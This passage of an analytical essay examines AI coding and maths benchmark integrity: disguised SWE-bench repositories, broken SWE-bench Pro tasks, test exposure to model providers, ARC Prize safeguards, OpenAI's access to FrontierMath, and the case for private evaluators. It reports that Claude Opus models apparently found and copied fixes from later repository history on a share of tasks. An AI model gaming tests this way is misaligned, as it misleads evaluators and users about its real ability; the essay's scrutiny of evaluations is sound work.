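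Chen and colleagues separate familiarity from difficulty better by keeping the task the same and disguising the repository. Their program renames files, functions and variables consistently, so `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. It also reorders the code, rewrites the parts near the bug without fixing it, and rewords the description. The tests still apply because the program changes the names in the model's edits back to the originals.

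On SWE-bench Verified, the full disguise lowered four models' scores by 6.0 to 14.4 points, and renaming had the largest effect of any single change. On tasks created after the models' release, the disguise did not lower scores, although the models needed more steps. So the disguise itself doesn't seem to make tasks much harder, which is good evidence that familiarity had raised the scores on SWE-bench Verified. The losses also differed enough between models that they could change the ranking of those with similar scores.

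As with Spider 2.0's public databases, familiarity isn't always an unfair advantage. Programmers who work on Django, one of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, benefit from a model that knows it well. Disguising the public part of SWE-bench Pro could show how much familiarity contributes to scores there. Scale could also publish its scores on the held-out tasks, so that readers could compare them with scores on published tasks from the same kind of project.

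Faulty tests are another possible cause of the gap. By July 2026 OpenAI had audited the public part and withdrawn its earlier recommendation to use SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review with AI agents found 200 broken tasks (27.4%) and a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1%). *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outsider's audit, estimates that 15–24% of tasks are unsolvable. The commercial tasks came from a similar process, but outsiders can't check them, just as they can't check BIRD's hidden test set.

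The best public score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Part of that rise came from looser limits, since GPT-5 (high) went from 25.9% to 41.8% when Scale relaxed them. More than a quarter of the tasks were broken, so a system scoring 80.3% must have passed some of them. It could pass some broken tasks without having memorized the solutions, because their tests were too lenient.

The public tasks came with the repository's full history, including the later change that fixed the problem, and some models found the answers there. Morph describes an audit in which Datacurve, the maker of a competing benchmark, judged that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had cheated this way on more than 12% of the tasks it reviewed. Datacurve did not flag GPT-5.4. A separate check of 100 tasks with Opus 4.6 and mini-swe-agent found copying in 21%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent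 of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because of such copying.

This complicates the comparison between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. If the commercial tasks also included the later history, Opus 4.6 could have copied fixes from code it had never seen in training, and its 3.7-point lead on those tasks would be weak evidence of its skill. Keeping a repository private does not prevent this kind of leak. Scale has not said which version of the agent software it used for these scores. Epoch AI deletes the later history before it runs SWE-bench Verified.

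In September 2026 Scale released a second version of the public part, which has 642 validated tasks and requires agents to work offline. Scores on it aren't comparable with scores on the original 731 tasks.

### Sending hidden tasks to a model's provider

As with Spider and BIRD, testing a model served online means sending the hidden questions to its provider. Testing a coding agent exposes even more, because the agent reads many files over many turns. Testing a model on the commercial part of SWE-bench Pro gives its provider the task descriptions and much of the start-ups' code. If Scale runs the marking itself, the provider doesn't receive the tests or the correct fixes, but its engineers could write solutions and train models on them. Deng and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify models' mistakes, but only on the public part, to avoid leaking the commercial one.

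The exposure is also unequal. An evaluator can run an open-weight model on its own computers without revealing the questions to the model's maker. Companies that serve their models online, however, can receive the whole test. If a company used what it received, its next model would have an unfair advantage in the ranking.

One safeguard is a contract that bars model providers from retaining test data. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles, requires this agreement from every provider it tests. Providers have a commercial reason to comply, since many business customers rely on similar promises. But the foundation can't search a company's servers for copies, and if the company's next model scores higher, the cause could be leaked puzzles or real improvement.

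ARC Prize also keeps separate sets for online and offline systems. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes 120 "semi-private" tasks, which carry some risk of leakage because commercial services have already received them, and 120 fully private tasks for the contest's final scoring. That scoring takes place on Kaggle without internet access, which protects the private tasks without relying on providers' promises. But it also excludes online models such as GPT and Claude, including many that people most want to compare, so nobody can check these models' semi-private scores against scores on the private set.

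Limiting the number of runs slows adaptive overfitting but does less to prevent leakage, since a single full run exposes every question to the provider. An evaluator could use a fresh batch of tasks for each run, but the smaller batches would make scores less precise. A score of 50% has a standard error of about 4.6 points on 120 independent tasks and about nine points on a batch of 30.

### FrontierMath and OpenAI's access

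In these cases, the evaluator tries to keep the test from the companies it tests. The arrangement was different for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and owns them. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for 50 problems whose solutions Epoch held back.

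Many contributors apparently did not know this when OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model in December 2024. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a complaint posted on the forum LessWrong, most people believed only Epoch would run the test and the questions could leak only through a provider's logs. The complaint relied partly on second-hand information, but Epoch then confirmed the funding and the access.

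Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. OpenAI denied using them to guide the development of o1 or o3. This denial matters more than the agreement because it also covers adaptive overfitting. Outsiders could not verify either statement, and nothing in the public exchange shows that OpenAI broke its word.

Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but he told readers that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the held-back set, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. That set was still unfinished, so OpenAI had announced the score before the main check on it existed. Even a finished set of 50 problems could show only a large inflation, because a score of 25% on it has a standard error of about six points.

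OpenAI's money may have made the benchmark possible, since expert-written problems are expensive, but Epoch could still have disclosed the arrangement before anyone announced a score. Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, promised to give future contributors clearer information about funding and access.

### The case for and against private evaluators

A private evaluator can use material that no public benchmark could include, such as the start-ups' code in SWE-bench Pro, which Scale has no legal right to publish. An evaluator can also run competing models under the same conditions. GPT-5.2 Codex scored 56.4% on SWE-bench Pro's public part with its maker's own setup and 41.0% with Scale's, a difference larger than most gaps between adjacent models on the leaderboard. A buyer who compared one company's own figure with Scale's figure for another could easily choose the wrong model.

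The objection is that readers have to trust the evaluator's competence and independence. OpenAI's reversal on SWE-bench Pro shows why competence matters. Scale had people check every task, and OpenAI recommended the benchmark after running its own contamination tests. OpenAI later found that about 30% of the public tasks were broken, which it could do only because those tasks were public. It now favours tests that experienced developers write specifically for evaluation. The tests in SWE-bench and SWE-bench Pro come from real projects, whose programmers wrote them to check one particular fix, not every correct solution.

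Independence is harder to judge, because good evaluations cost money and AI companies have the most reason to pay for them. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI laboratories and says that these do not influence its testing. Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale in June 2025, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 now leads both of Scale's published SWE-bench Pro rankings. This is not evidence that the scores are wrong. Outsiders can check the model's lead on the public tasks by rerunning them, but they can't check its lead on commercial code. An evaluator with no financial tie to Meta could do so if Scale and the start-ups gave it access to the 276 commercial tasks.
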